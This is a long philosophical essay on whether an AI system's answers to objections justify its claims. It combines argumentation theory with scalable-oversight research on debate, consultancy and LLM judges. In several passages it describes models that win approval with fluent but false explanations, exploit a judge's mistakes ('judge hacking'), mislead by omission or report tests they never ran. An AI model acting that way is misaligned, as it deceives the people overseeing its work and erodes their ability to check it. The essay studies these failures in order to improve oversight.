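# When an AI system's answers to objections justify its claims

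## The question and the terms it needs

When an AI system makes a claim, a person or another AI system can object to it, and the first system can reply. Philosophers of argument have long studied such exchanges between people, and AI safety researchers now study them with AI systems. When people could not have worked out a claim for themselves, hearing objections and replies may be their best way to decide whether to believe it. But it is hard to say how much the replies support the claim.

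Suppose the manager of a village hall, who cannot read code, asks an AI model to write a program that lists every pair of bookings that clash. The model writes the program and states that it is correct. A second model objects that the program may report only one of the two clashes among three bookings for the same day: one from 9:00 to 17:00, one from 10:00 to 11:00, and one from 12:00 to 13:00. The long booking clashes with both short ones.

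The model might run the program on those bookings and show the output, which includes both clashes. It might instead argue that the program catches every clash because it sorts the bookings by starting time, which puts any two that clash next to each other, and then compares each booking with the next. Or it might concede that the program misses a clash and rewrite it to compare every booking with every other.

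The explanation reads well, and a busy manager could easily accept it without checking, but it is false. After sorting, the 10:00 booking sits between the other two, so a program that compares only neighbours never compares the 9:00 booking with the 12:00 one.

### Truth, justification and what an arguer owes

This exchange mixes three questions. The first is whether the claim is true, that is, whether the program lists every clash for any set of bookings. The second is whether the manager is justified in relying on the claim, given what she has seen. The third is whether the model has done what anyone who argues for a claim owes to a critic.

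A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The model might have written a program that compares every pair, but answered the objection with the mistaken explanation about neighbours. The claim is then true, but a manager who accepts it because of that explanation is right by luck. Or she might watch the program handle the three bookings and forty other sets correctly, and only later find that it fails when a party runs past midnight. She can reasonably say she had good reasons to accept the claim, and the model met every objection raised, but the program was wrong all along.

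Philosophers disagree about whether arguers must answer their critics. Johnson (2001), in *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, defended a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to respond to all the objections and criticisms that people direct at an argument. He argued mainly that someone who wants to persuade an audience by reasons cannot expect to succeed while an objection stands, and that the audience can rationally withhold acceptance until the arguer has dealt with it. Others deny the duty, mainly because they think it would demand too much of arguers.

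Johnson makes the obligation to respond conditional on the arguer wishing to stay in the exchange. We can therefore ask whether a language model's replies meet the standard without first deciding whether it can have moral duties. He also notes that an arguer can be justified in leaving an objection unanswered and still seem to be evading it. For example, if a critic repeats a complaint that a test has already settled, the model does nothing wrong by ignoring it, but a manager who missed the test sees only that the model didn't reply.

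Of the three questions, the manager has to settle the one about justification before she uses the program. She can't directly check whether the claim is true, and the model's good conduct matters to her mainly as a sign of something else.

### How verdicts train a language model

Both models in the example are language models. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

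P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The model writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that text as probable as they can. This objective does not measure whether the text is true. Nor does this training make the model an assistant. Lambert gives an example in which a model at this stage receives the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

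Further training turns such a model into one that answers questions. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Then they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a scorer gives each one a rating, called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of highly rated answers more likely. In the classic recipe, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

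The scorer can also be a language model that reads an answer and gives a verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn verdicts into numbers by asking the judging model about the same solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, its author receives a reward of 0.75. If a critic has argued against it, the critic receives the remaining 0.25. The judging model reads only the text that the two sides present, not the private reasoning that came before it.

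This kind of training strengthens the answers the judge favors. Those answers are correct only when the judge is right, which is why Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

### Overseeing work that people cannot check directly

The manager's predicament is common even among people who do read code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it thoroughly. OpenAI, where the team works, therefore trained a model to review proposed changes and comment on problems it finds. Code authors respond to 52.7% of its comments by changing the code. By October 2025 the model was reviewing every change made inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside it, so exchanges like the one in the village hall are already routine. The paper also warns that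 engineers could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Answers can be hard to check because there are too many of them or because the task is difficult. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result. Harder still are tasks where the answer's flaws are so subtle that people who can see the answer still need someone to point them out.

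Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this definition alongside an older one, which stresses making good use of limited human attention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the demanding condition that an oversight method must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning under review.

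Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group with no medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both good research and rubbish. They must not consult a doctor or the medical literature. The group should get the right advice and also end up with "justified confidence" that it is right, so the engineering goal includes justification as well as truth.

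Whether anyone practises scalable oversight yet depends on how the term is defined. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI article, Trębacz presents the code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. Both can be right, because a reviewer whose comments engineers can accept or ignore is a much looser form of oversight than a protocol in which a weaker judge must rule on a stronger system's claim.

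Objections are attractive for this purpose because confirming a bug is easier than finding one, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) points out. The manager could never have found a weakness in the code herself. But once somebody gives her three bookings, she can count the clashes and check whether the program's list matches.

### The vocabulary of objections and answers

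An *objection* is a reason given against a claim, against one of its premises, or against the step from the premises to the claim. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, finds much the same division in logic textbooks. The three bookings are an objection to the claim itself, because they are meant to show that the program gives a wrong result. A critic who denied that the program sorts anything would attack a premise of the model's explanation. A critic who accepted that it sorts, but denied that clashing bookings must then be neighbours, would attack the step from the premises to the claim. Theorists disagree over whether a question alone can be an objection. Under the definition used here, "Are you sure?" is not one, because it gives no reason.

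An *answer* is whatever the system says or changes in reply to an objection, including conceding, revising and withdrawing. So repairing the program is an answer, as are the test and the explanation.

The *critic* is the person or model that raises objections, and the *judge* is the person or model that then decides whether to accept the claim. Here the judge is the manager. A claim *survives* an objection if the judge thinks it still stands after the answer. When the answer is the concession, the claim about the original program does not survive, and the claim about the repaired program is a new one that no critic has tested yet. If the answer is the false explanation and the manager believes it, the original claim survives. Critics can also be wrong, since the bookings they cite may turn out to be harmless. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger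 Models* that judges should treat a critic's statements as claims to verify, not as testimony to summarise.

A *debate* is a protocol in which models argue against each other before a judge, usually one weaker than they are. In the original version, by Irving and colleagues, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Each model is trained to win. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Elasky and colleagues use a variant in which one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it.

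A *rebuttal* is a turn in which a debater replies to the other side's criticism. In the longer of the formats that Kenton and colleagues use, the judge reads a solution, then a critique, then the rebuttal. Philosophers use the word more widely. Walton calls any argument directed against an earlier argument a rebuttal, so the critic's opening move would count as one too. He calls a rebuttal that succeeds a refutation.

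In *consultancy*, the protocol that debate is compared with, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. If the manager had no critic and questioned the model until she felt satisfied, she would be running a consultancy, and so is almost anyone who questions a chatbot about its answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, while Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own answer. This affects any comparison, because debate can more easily outperform a consultant who must defend falsehoods half the time.

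In *self-critique*, a model raises objections to its own output and revises the output to address them. Saunders and colleagues split this into two steps, in which a model first writes a critique of an answer and then writes a new answer that addresses the critique. The booking model would be doing self-critique if it looked for awkward bookings before anyone complained.

The last term is the *threshold*, the standard that the answers must meet before anyone may rely on the claim for a given purpose. A hall can use a low threshold if it can resolve a booking mistake by apologising and moving a yoga class, but a hospital scheduling operating theatres needs a higher one. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the judge fixes the threshold before the exchange begins, so a charming reply cannot lower it. Each check that the claim passes adds evidence,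 and the judge accepts the claim once the total crosses the threshold. The judge rejects the claim if it fails a check or if the agreed number of rounds runs out first.

### Why a fluent answer is weak evidence

An answer supports a claim to the extent that the system would have found the answer harder to give if the claim were false. Suppose a system claims that its program correctly lists clashes between bookings, and a critic who suspects a fault supplies some bookings to test it. If the program has that fault, it will not produce the right list for those bookings. But the system could write a smooth paragraph about sorting whether or not the program was correct, so the paragraph would not support the claim.

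Training can make this worse. If thousands of judges who, like the manager, don't read code keep accepting explanations of that sort, each acceptance raises the reward, and each round of training makes similar explanations more likely, for broken programs as well as working ones. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Michael and colleagues write that if human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings produces models that "merely *sound* truthful". Saunders and colleagues likewise expect that careless checking can teach a model to give solutions that look good but are systematically flawed. In the extreme case, called judge hacking, a model wins approval by exploiting a judge's regular mistakes.

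An explanation also doesn't have to describe how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues stress that a plausible explanation is not the same as a faithful one, and conclude that a user should ask whether the explanation's content holds up when checked. Even accurate content can mislead by omission. For example, the model could truthfully report that the program handled twenty sets of bookings, but leave out that none included an all-day event.

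The explanation about sorting is still useful to the manager because it makes a definite claim, that clashing bookings always end up side by side. She can write the three bookings down in order and see that they do not. Zhang and colleagues treat clarifications in much the same way, as guides to later checks and not as evidence themselves. For a check to count as evidence, they require a known chance that it will expose an error however the model responds. Test output shown by the model may not meet that requirement, because a language model can make up the result of a test it never ran about as easily as it can write an explanation. The manager should therefore enter the three bookings herself, or have them run by software that the model does not control.

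## Whether answering objections makes a claim justified or only shows that it is

Some philosophers think that answering an objection well only shows that a person's claim was already justified. Others think that being justified consists in being able to give such answers. The difference matters for anyone who tests AI systems by objecting to their claims. If justification consists in the ability to answer, a system that can meet every objection to a claim is justified in making it. If answers only show justification, a system can argue badly for a claim despite having excellent grounds, or argue very well without any.

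### A state and an activity

Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, distinguished being justified in a belief from justifying it. Being justified is a state a person is in, while justifying is something she does, such as giving evidence to a doubter. Someone who sees milk on the table may be justified in believing it is there without having done anything to show that it is. Most of what people know by perception is like this. If people had to argue for a belief before they were justified in it, they would know many things by perception without being justified in believing them, and justification could not be a requirement for knowledge.

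Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, describes Alston's fuller theory and then argues against it. In that theory, a belief is justified when it rests on a ground, such as a visual experience, that reliably indicates its truth. What the believer says under questioning does not affect whether she is justified, and she may be justified even if she could not defend the belief at all. Robert Audi, who sides with Alston, compares her to a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it.

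Leite holds that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend one's belief adequately when asked under appropriate conditions. He begins with a man who insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly don't support it, and has no reply when somebody points this out. Most people would say that he should find better reasons or give up the claim. Leite requires only the ability to defend a belief, so an adult who sees milk can be justified in believing it is there before anybody questions him.

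Leite's main argument is about what connects a belief to the reasons someone holds it for. A person can have excellent evidence for a belief but hold it out of wishful thinking, so any theory has to explain what makes a reason *hers*. Alston thinks this depends on what caused the belief. On his view, the connection exists before anyone asks about it, and a person who states her reasons is reporting a fact about her own psychology. Leite replies that people who are challenged usually consider what supports the belief, rather than trying to remember how they formed it. If someone asks the manager of a village hall why she thinks Friday is free, she might find that the diary shows no bookings and defend her belief on that basis. In doing so, she makes it her reason. Answering can therefore determine part of what makes her justified.

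### The argument from answerability

Leite's view has relatives in the work of David Annis and Robert Brandom, and together they suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Whoever asserts a claim takes on a responsibility to answer for it.
2. Whoever cannot answer a relevant objection to a claim is not justified in believing it.
3. Whoever can answer every relevant objection to a claim is justified in believing it.

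If all three hold, being justified and being able to answer objections go together. None of these philosophers defends the argument in quite this bare form, and their departures from it are important.

Two examples can help test whether answering objections makes a claim justified or only shows that it is. A hall caretaker recognises regular visitors by their footsteps on the stairs. She is nearly always right but cannot say what she listens for. An estate agent tells the buyers of a house that its roof is sound. He can answer all their worries and has come to believe what he tells them, but the roof leaks.

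The premise about assertion comes from Brandom. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) explains Brandom's view that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and allows others to keep score, by working out what follows from her words and challenging her when it conflicts with something else she has said. If she cannot resolve the conflict, she may lose her entitlement to the claim. She is also answerable for consequences she never noticed. For example, if a model says its program compares each booking only with the next one, the model is committed to the claim that the program misses some clashes, whether or not it acknowledges this.

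This is a plausible account of what speakers owe, and it resembles the duty to respond that Johnson defended. But the caretaker who hears a familiar step and says nothing still has a belief that is either justified or not. The estate agent has risked his reputation by vouching for the roof and will have to face the buyers when it rains, but that gives him no better grounds for thinking the roof sound. The argument needs its other premises to get from what speakers owe to what believers are justified in believing.

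Annis offers a version of the premise that an unanswered objection defeats justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, he held that a person is justified only if she can meet certain objections that express real doubts, and that it matters who raises them. *A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification* (Annis 1978) gives the example of Jones, who has no medical training and believes that a virus causes polio. Jones remembers a newspaper reporting that Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, said so. That is good enough in ordinary conversation, but a candidate who said only that in an examination for a medical degree would seem to fall far short of knowledge. So the same belief, on the same evidence, can be justified in one context and not in another.

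The caretaker seems to be a counterexample to Leite's view, because she has nothing to say when someone asks how she knows who is on the stairs. Leite can partly accommodate her, since he holds that a claim properly ends a demand for reasons when the speaker correctly and responsibly takes there to be no reason to doubt it. The caretaker can say that she knows the step and that nobody has given her a reason to doubt it. If a critic then tells her that a new tenant wears the same boots as one of the regulars, she does need an answer. But the boots are evidence against her belief, and such evidence also matters on Alston's view.

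A three-year-old who sees the milk is a harder case, because she can't say even as much as the caretaker. Perrine, in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite’s Localism*, notes that Leite accepts that young children and animals have no justified beliefs of the kind he is interested in. Leite sees nothing odd in judging adults by a standard that fits their greater abilities. That may be fair to adults, but the ability to answer objections is a poor test of whether to trust a source. It makes sense for a parent to believe the child about whether any milk is left, and for an engineer to heed a program that identifies faulty welds accurately but gives no reasons.

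The estate agent example casts doubt on the premise that answering every relevant objection is enough for justification. If the relevant objections are the ones his buyers can think of, the premise implies that he is justified in believing that a leaking roof is sound. A follower of Annis might say that he is justified relative to the buyers but would not be relative to a panel of surveyors. That is consistent, but it doesn't help the buyers decide whether to pay for the house.

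Leite has a stricter reply. As Perrine sets out the theory, the reasons in a defence must actually be good, and the speaker must be justified in believing each of them. The defence must finally rest on claims that there is in fact no reason to doubt. For Leite this means that no true proposition, whether or not the speaker knows of it, counts against the claim or the way she acquired it. A damp patch in the loft that nobody has mentioned is therefore enough to make the estate agent's claim unjustified.

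This answers the charge that Leite rewards glibness. It also means that, even on the theory most favourable to answering objections, a listener who has heard a flawless defence can't yet conclude that the speaker is justified. Whether the estate agent is justified depends on the damp patch, which may never come up. The exchange may determine which reasons are the agent's own, but whether they are good reasons depends on the state of the roof.

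In his published reply to Leite, Perrine leaves aside the question about children and asks whether the theory works on its own terms. He first criticizes the rule for when a speaker may stop giving reasons. In an example of Leite's, a woman comes out of her study and says that her sister is unhappy with her job. Her spouse asks why she thinks so, and she says that her mother has just told her on the phone. It would be absurd for the spouse to then ask why she thinks it was her mother, so the demand for reasons ends there. But Perrine points out that, on a natural reading, there was no reason to doubt the remark about the sister either, since it was true, the mother was honest and there was no evidence against it. Leite's rule would therefore have allowed the woman to refuse to answer the spouse's first question, even though it was reasonable. Leite grants that one can read the example this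 way but says that one need not.

Perrine also argues that Leite's theory leads to a vicious regress. When a speaker has run out of other reasons for a claim, Leite lets her defend it by saying that there is no reason to doubt it. But she must be justified in believing that too, so she must be able to say that there is no reason to doubt that there is no reason to doubt it, and so on. Leite thinks she only has to be able to take these steps, not actually take them. If Perrine is right that the regress is still vicious, some beliefs must get their justification from something other than the believer's further answers, as Alston's belief about the milk gets it from his seeing the milk.

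In the example of the sister, the spouse had no reason to doubt the woman's remark, but also had no reason yet to believe it apart from her word. People often ask for reasons because they want grounds for believing the claim themselves. Whether or not the woman's answer affected her own justification, it gave her spouse a justification that the spouse had lacked, which the dispute tends to obscure.

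### Good reasons and good rules

Theorists of argument have a similar disagreement. In pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, an argument's merit depends on the part it plays in a regulated exchange called a critical discussion. The parties state their dispute, agree on rules and starting premises, argue, and then decide whether the defender may maintain the claim. The procedure counts as reasonable if it helps to resolve disagreements and the parties accept it.

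Since the early 1990s, John Biro and Harvey Siegel have objected that people can follow such rules perfectly and end up believing something they have no good reason to believe. *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges* (Garssen and van Laar, 2010) repeats one of Biro and Siegel's examples before replying to it. Two voters believe that the most handsome candidate should win the election. They disagree about who that is, discuss it according to the rules, and agree to vote for candidate C. The discussion resolves their dispute, but their conclusion is absurd. Biro and Siegel add that the parties might also agree to use a bad rule of inference, such as the gambler's fallacy, which treats a run of losses as a sign that a win is due.

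Garssen and van Laar accept that the voters have argued reasonably, because the result of a critical discussion always depends on what the parties took for granted. People most need argument when they have no agreed way of telling what is true, and in those cases an onlooker who rejects a premise as absurd may be wrong. They suggest, for example, that handsomeness may turn out to indicate political strength. They also ask who decides what counts as a known truth or a justified belief when the matter is contentious. The parties may not adopt any inference rule they like, however. A rule must help them test claims critically, and if it doesn't, they reach only a "pseudo-resolution".

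Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, took the reply about the voters as a concession. They also argued that a theory can't rely on criticism without the idea of a good reason. Suppose someone claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic says it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another says it has many beautiful canals. Only the first remark, if true, gives a reason to reject the claim. Telling the two apart requires judging what supports what. Pragma-dialecticians must therefore either bring justification back into their theory, which would make it epistemic, or say nothing about which arguments are good.

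The two sides also disagree about where a defence may stop. Garssen and van Laar say it can stop at premises both parties have accepted. Siegel and Biro reply that a premise can need support even if nobody challenges it, and that it has enough when the total evidence for it is sufficient. For example, somebody who watched the 2010 World Cup final, read about it afterwards and heard people discussing it in the pub is justified in believing that the Netherlands lost, even without a guarantee that the belief is true.

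Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, restates that the procedure tests whether a claim is tenable in the face of criticism, and that its designers did not intend it to produce agreement about the truth or a final justification. This removes much of the conflict, because a critical discussion can settle whether a claim survives a particular critic's objections without settling whether anyone has good reason to believe it. Both camps have described their theories as complementary.

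Siegel and Biro's question, though, is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system's claim. Suppose that both models in the village hall example assume that clashing bookings always end up side by side once the program has sorted them. The critic asks whether the program really sorts the bookings, and the author proves that it does. Both keep to every rule, but the manager gets a faulty program because their shared assumption is false. In a critical discussion, the parties may not question their agreed premises once the argument is under way, so she needs a critic who is free to question them. She also still faces Garssen and van Laar's question of who is to decide, because she doesn't know which premises are bad.

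### The system's justification and the user's

In most of these examples, the person who answers also holds the belief. When an AI system answers, its user needs to know whether *she* is justified in accepting the claim. Several recent writers argue that the system itself cannot be justified, because it doesn't really give reasons, hold beliefs or assert anything.

Muhammad tests this with Brandom's standard. If, as Leite thinks, a speaker can settle on her reasons while answering, then a model need not be faulted for an explanation that leaves out how it reached its claim. Under Brandom's standard, the model must then be bound by what it has said. In November 2025 Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and favoured regulation, arguing in part that adults should be free to choose and that such companions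 can give lonely people "genuine comfort".

Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting". The model agreed that these were serious concerns and said they strengthened the case for regulation, but it did not revisit its premise about free choice, which manipulation would undermine. He then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and damage their mental health. The model said this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that a ban would become easier to defend if the data showed severe and widespread harm. It never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model could describe a revision without making one, and that such explanations, which his title calls "reason-shaped prose", are not yet clear cases of giving reasons.

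Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have hedged in the same way. He replies that people belong to a practice in which others can later hold them to what they said, while nothing comparable binds Claude. This difference is real, since a concession in one conversation may have no effect on what a model says in the next. But the evidence is thin, as Muhammad partly admits, because he held one short exchange with one model. The studies were also imaginary ones he stipulated, and a careful person should answer with an "if" as well. To show that a model doesn't stand by its withdrawals, one would want to give it real evidence and see whether it keeps using the claim it gave up.

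Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a much broader claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a language model's output as a random walk through a network of words, in which no step depends on what is true. People check claims against evidence and revise them, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a generative system has "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". If a critic objects, the model can only produce further plausible text. They think the problem remains even when the model is accurate, because a user who receives a finished answer has skipped the work of judging it.

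The description of how models produce text does not by itself show that they never test a claim. A person's speech can be described as a sequence of muscle movements, none of which is sensitive to truth, but the person may still test claims. Models can also be seen doing some of what the paper says they can't, as when one runs a program, finds that it fails and rewrites it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that such tools sit outside the model and make it more convincing without making it know more. But they accept that external mechanisms can tie its output to the facts. A user deciding whether to believe a claim does not need the test to happen inside the model.

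*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), a LessWrong essay, explains how listeners can rely on the many claims they have to believe but can't check. Someone who asserts something stakes her reputation on it. Others can ask her follow-up questions, compare her account with other people's, trace it to its source, and trust her less next time if she was wrong. TsviBT argues that text from a language model has no thinker behind it who could play this role, so readers should not treat it as if someone were vouching for it.

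Some of this depends on disputed views about minds, and several readers objected in the comments that models do investigate and correct themselves. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) argues that disputes over whether models take part in language conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. One distinction he draws on is between the role words play in inference and the way a representation tracks its surroundings. A model's answer could do well in one respect and badly in the other. For example, the manager can draw conclusions from an explanation about sorting, and press the model on them, even if nothing in the model tracks her bookings.

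Another commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* made a point that doesn't depend on what models are. The commenter imagined two posts on the forum. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim in arithmetic, and anyone can easily verify the refutation. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam War veterans. If it turned out that a language model had produced both, the number would be worth as much as before, because anyone could still check it. The accounts would be worthless, because they were only worth reading as reports from people who were there.

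Answers to objections vary in the same way. When the manager enters the three bookings herself and sees both clashes in the list, she is justified in believing that the program handles those bookings. Alston would say she is justified because she can see the result, as he can see the milk. Leite can agree that she is justified, but on the grounds that she could defend her belief to anybody who asked. Neither has to decide whether the model believes, asserts or means anything.

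It is different if the model merely reports that it ran the test. Alston imagines someone who believes, on an unsubstantiated rumour, that Menachem Begin, then Israel's prime minister, has told his cabinet he will resign. Such an announcement would be good evidence that Begin will resign, but the rumour alone does not justify expecting him to. The manager is in much the same position if she knows about the test only from the model's report, unless she has independent grounds for trusting such reports. She might be blameless in accepting the report if she had good reason to think her evidence adequate. Alston distinguishes that from having adequate evidence, and only adequate evidence makes it likely that the program works.

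A manager who checks a claim herself must still understand why the result bears on it. In Perrine's account of Leite's theory, someone who believes one thing on the basis of another has to be justified in thinking that the second supports the first. If the manager sees a green tick appear on the screen but has no idea what produced it, she lacks that justification. An answer that can be checked in principle can therefore still be of no use to the person who has to decide.

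She cannot check some answers at all, and for those she has to rely on the model's record. She can do this without treating the model as a witness. People reasonably trust a thermometer that has agreed with other thermometers in the past, even though it doesn't assert or defend anything, and a model could earn trust in the same way. Its record would have to come from the same kind of question, with critics pressing it as hard as they do now. The record would also have to include false claims, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the model answers just as smoothly when it is wrong.

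## What an adequate answer is and which objections need one

A listener has to tell good answers from bad ones, whether answers make a claim justified or only show that it is justified. She also has to decide which objections deserve an answer, because nobody can hear them all. Ralph Johnson, who defended the arguer's duty to respond, worked on both problems for years and was amazed at how little other theorists had written about them.

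### Five responses to an objection

Johnson's *Responding To Objections* (2006) lists five responses an arguer can make when a critic raises an objection. The arguer can dismiss the objection, giving a reason, and keep his argument as it was. He can concede that the objection has some force and amend the argument slightly. If the objection is more serious, he can rework the argument into a new one, which Johnson calls its dialectical successor. He can abandon the argument, as Bertrand Russell abandoned his theory of judgment after an objection from Wittgenstein. Or he can ask for time, which only postpones the choice among the other four. When a model runs its program on the critic's three bookings before replying, this is in effect the fifth response.

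Johnson distinguishes an argument's *identity* from its *integrity* to tell a small amendment from a reworking. Two arguments are identical if the same propositions support the same conclusion in the same way, even if the premises are in a different order or a sentence is changed from active to passive. An argument's integrity is its essence, which can survive slight changes in what the premises say, though Johnson admits that he can't define it precisely.

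Johnson's example concerns Windsor, Ontario, where he taught. Arthur Hailey called the city "grimy" in his novel *Wheels*. A Canadian senator replied that Hailey was wrong, because Windsor had one of the best flower parks in Canada, fine schools, and hard-working and tolerant people. Suppose a critic objects that the park is not a flower park, since it consists mainly of roses. The senator can say instead that Windsor has one of the best rose gardens in Canada. Strictly speaking, he now has a different argument, but Johnson thinks the argument's integrity is intact. Suppose instead the critic says that Windsor's schools have been below provincial standards for five years, and the senator can't deny it. He then has to drop the claim about schools, and the remaining argument is a successor to his first one.

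Under Johnson's test, an objection is weak if the arguer can answer it satisfactorily and preserve the argument's integrity, and strong if it forces him to rework the argument or give it up.

The test measures damage to the argument, but a listener usually cares more about damage to the claim. Good schools are hardly evidence that a city is clean, so the senator's case against "grimy" is about as good without them. A small change to the argument can also seriously damage the claim. If the model in the village hall changes "the program lists every clash" to "the program lists every clash between neighbouring bookings", it adds only three words, but the manager can no longer use the program for what she wanted. Johnson could say that this amendment destroys the argument's integrity, but without a definition of integrity, a manager who doesn't read code might not notice. She would do better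 to ask what the amended claim still allows her to do.

### What an answer has to contain

An arguer who changes nothing in response to an objection has not shown that it was weak, because he may not have answered it. Johnson's example is a dispute about illocutionary force, which is what a speaker does in saying something, as when a bride says "I do" and so gets married. The idea is central to John Searle's philosophy of language. In 1964 L. Jonathan Cohen argued in detail that there are no such forces and that the notions of meaning and implication can replace them. Searle replied four years later in a footnote, where he reported Cohen's conclusion and added, "This conclusion seems unwarranted." When one of Johnson's students asked about this, Searle said he had not thought Cohen's article worth answering directly.

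Johnson finds this inadequate because Searle gives no grounds. Searle may have had excellent grounds, and he regarded the article around the footnote as an indirect answer, but a reader of the footnote learns only that he disagrees. A chatbot also gives no grounds when it tells a worried user that her concern is understandable but the program handles such cases correctly.

Johnson (2007), in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, sets out what an arguer must do to reject an objection and keep the argument. The arguer must state the objection accurately and argue that it fails, without simply repeating the premises that the critic has questioned. Any new material must not contradict the argument's premises, stated or implied, or require an essential change to the argument.

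The manager can check some of this without reading code. The critic's objection was about a long booking that clashes with two short ones. If the model replied that the program correctly reports two overlapping bookings, she could compare the reply with the objection and see that it answers an easier one. She could also notice if the model contradicted itself, for example by first explaining that the program compares each booking only with the next, and then answering the objection by saying that it compares every pair. She would know that the two statements can't both be true, even if she didn't know which one was. A model that concedes the objection may contradict what it said before, as long as it admits doing so.

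The grounds are harder to assess. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), Johnson suggests judging an answer like any other argument, by asking whether its premises are relevant, sufficient and acceptable. Govier, who holds a similar view of good arguments, points out in *Arguing Forever?* (1997) that an argument can pass such tests and still have a false conclusion. Premises can be acceptable to an audience but untrue, and good grounds can fall short of proof.

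The model's explanation about sorting is a case of this. It deals with the bookings the critic raised, offers a relevant reason, and contradicts nothing the model has said. The manager has no reason to reject the premise that clashing bookings end up next to each other. Someone who scored models' answers only on Johnson's conditions would rate the explanation highly without checking that premise. An answer that fails the conditions is bad, but the manager can't conclude much when an answer seems to her to meet them.

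It also helps to ask what supports the claim after the answer. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, treats objections as *defeaters*. Suppose someone believes a claim on the basis of some evidence. A defeater is something true, or something she is justified in believing, that would leave her without justification for the claim if she added it to her evidence. A rebutting defeater gives her reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater only removes her grounds for believing it. For example, learning that a witness has a motive to lie removes her reason to believe him, but what he said may still be true.

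Aikin divides replies in a similar way. A *restoring* reply makes the original evidence count again, for example by showing that the motive belonged to another man of the same name. A *reestablishing* reply supplies new evidence, such as better witnesses. Suppose the critic says that the model never ran the test it reported. If a log on the hall's computer shows that the test took place, the manager can trust the report again. If she runs the test herself and it succeeds, she has a new reason to believe that the program handles those bookings, but she still has reason to doubt the report. She should then be wary of anything else she believes only because the model reported it.

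### Whether every objection needs an answer

Johnson regards answers to objections as part of an argument. He says a full argument has an *illative core*, the premises and conclusion, and a *dialectical tier*, in which the arguer deals with objections and rival positions. People argue about matters in dispute, so their listeners often know that there are objections. Johnson holds that an arguer should both be rational and appear so, a requirement he calls *manifest rationality*. Someone who does not address a well-known objection does not appear rational.

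Govier saw much in favour of this. If a cogent argument can have a false conclusion, other people may have cogent arguments for the opposite conclusion, and an arguer who wants to persuade them has to deal with those arguments. She also described Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people, aged 14 to 70, about questions such as what causes unemployment. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view. One said "I seem to have covered everything" when invited to think about the issue as someone else might.

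But Govier also found a regress, in a passage that *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* quotes. An answer to an objection is itself an argument, so if every argument needs a dialectical tier, each answer needs one too, and so do the answers in that tier, without end. Even if each argument drew only two objections, the first round would take two answers, the second four and the tenth 1,024. Nobody can have a duty to produce an infinite number of arguments for one conclusion.

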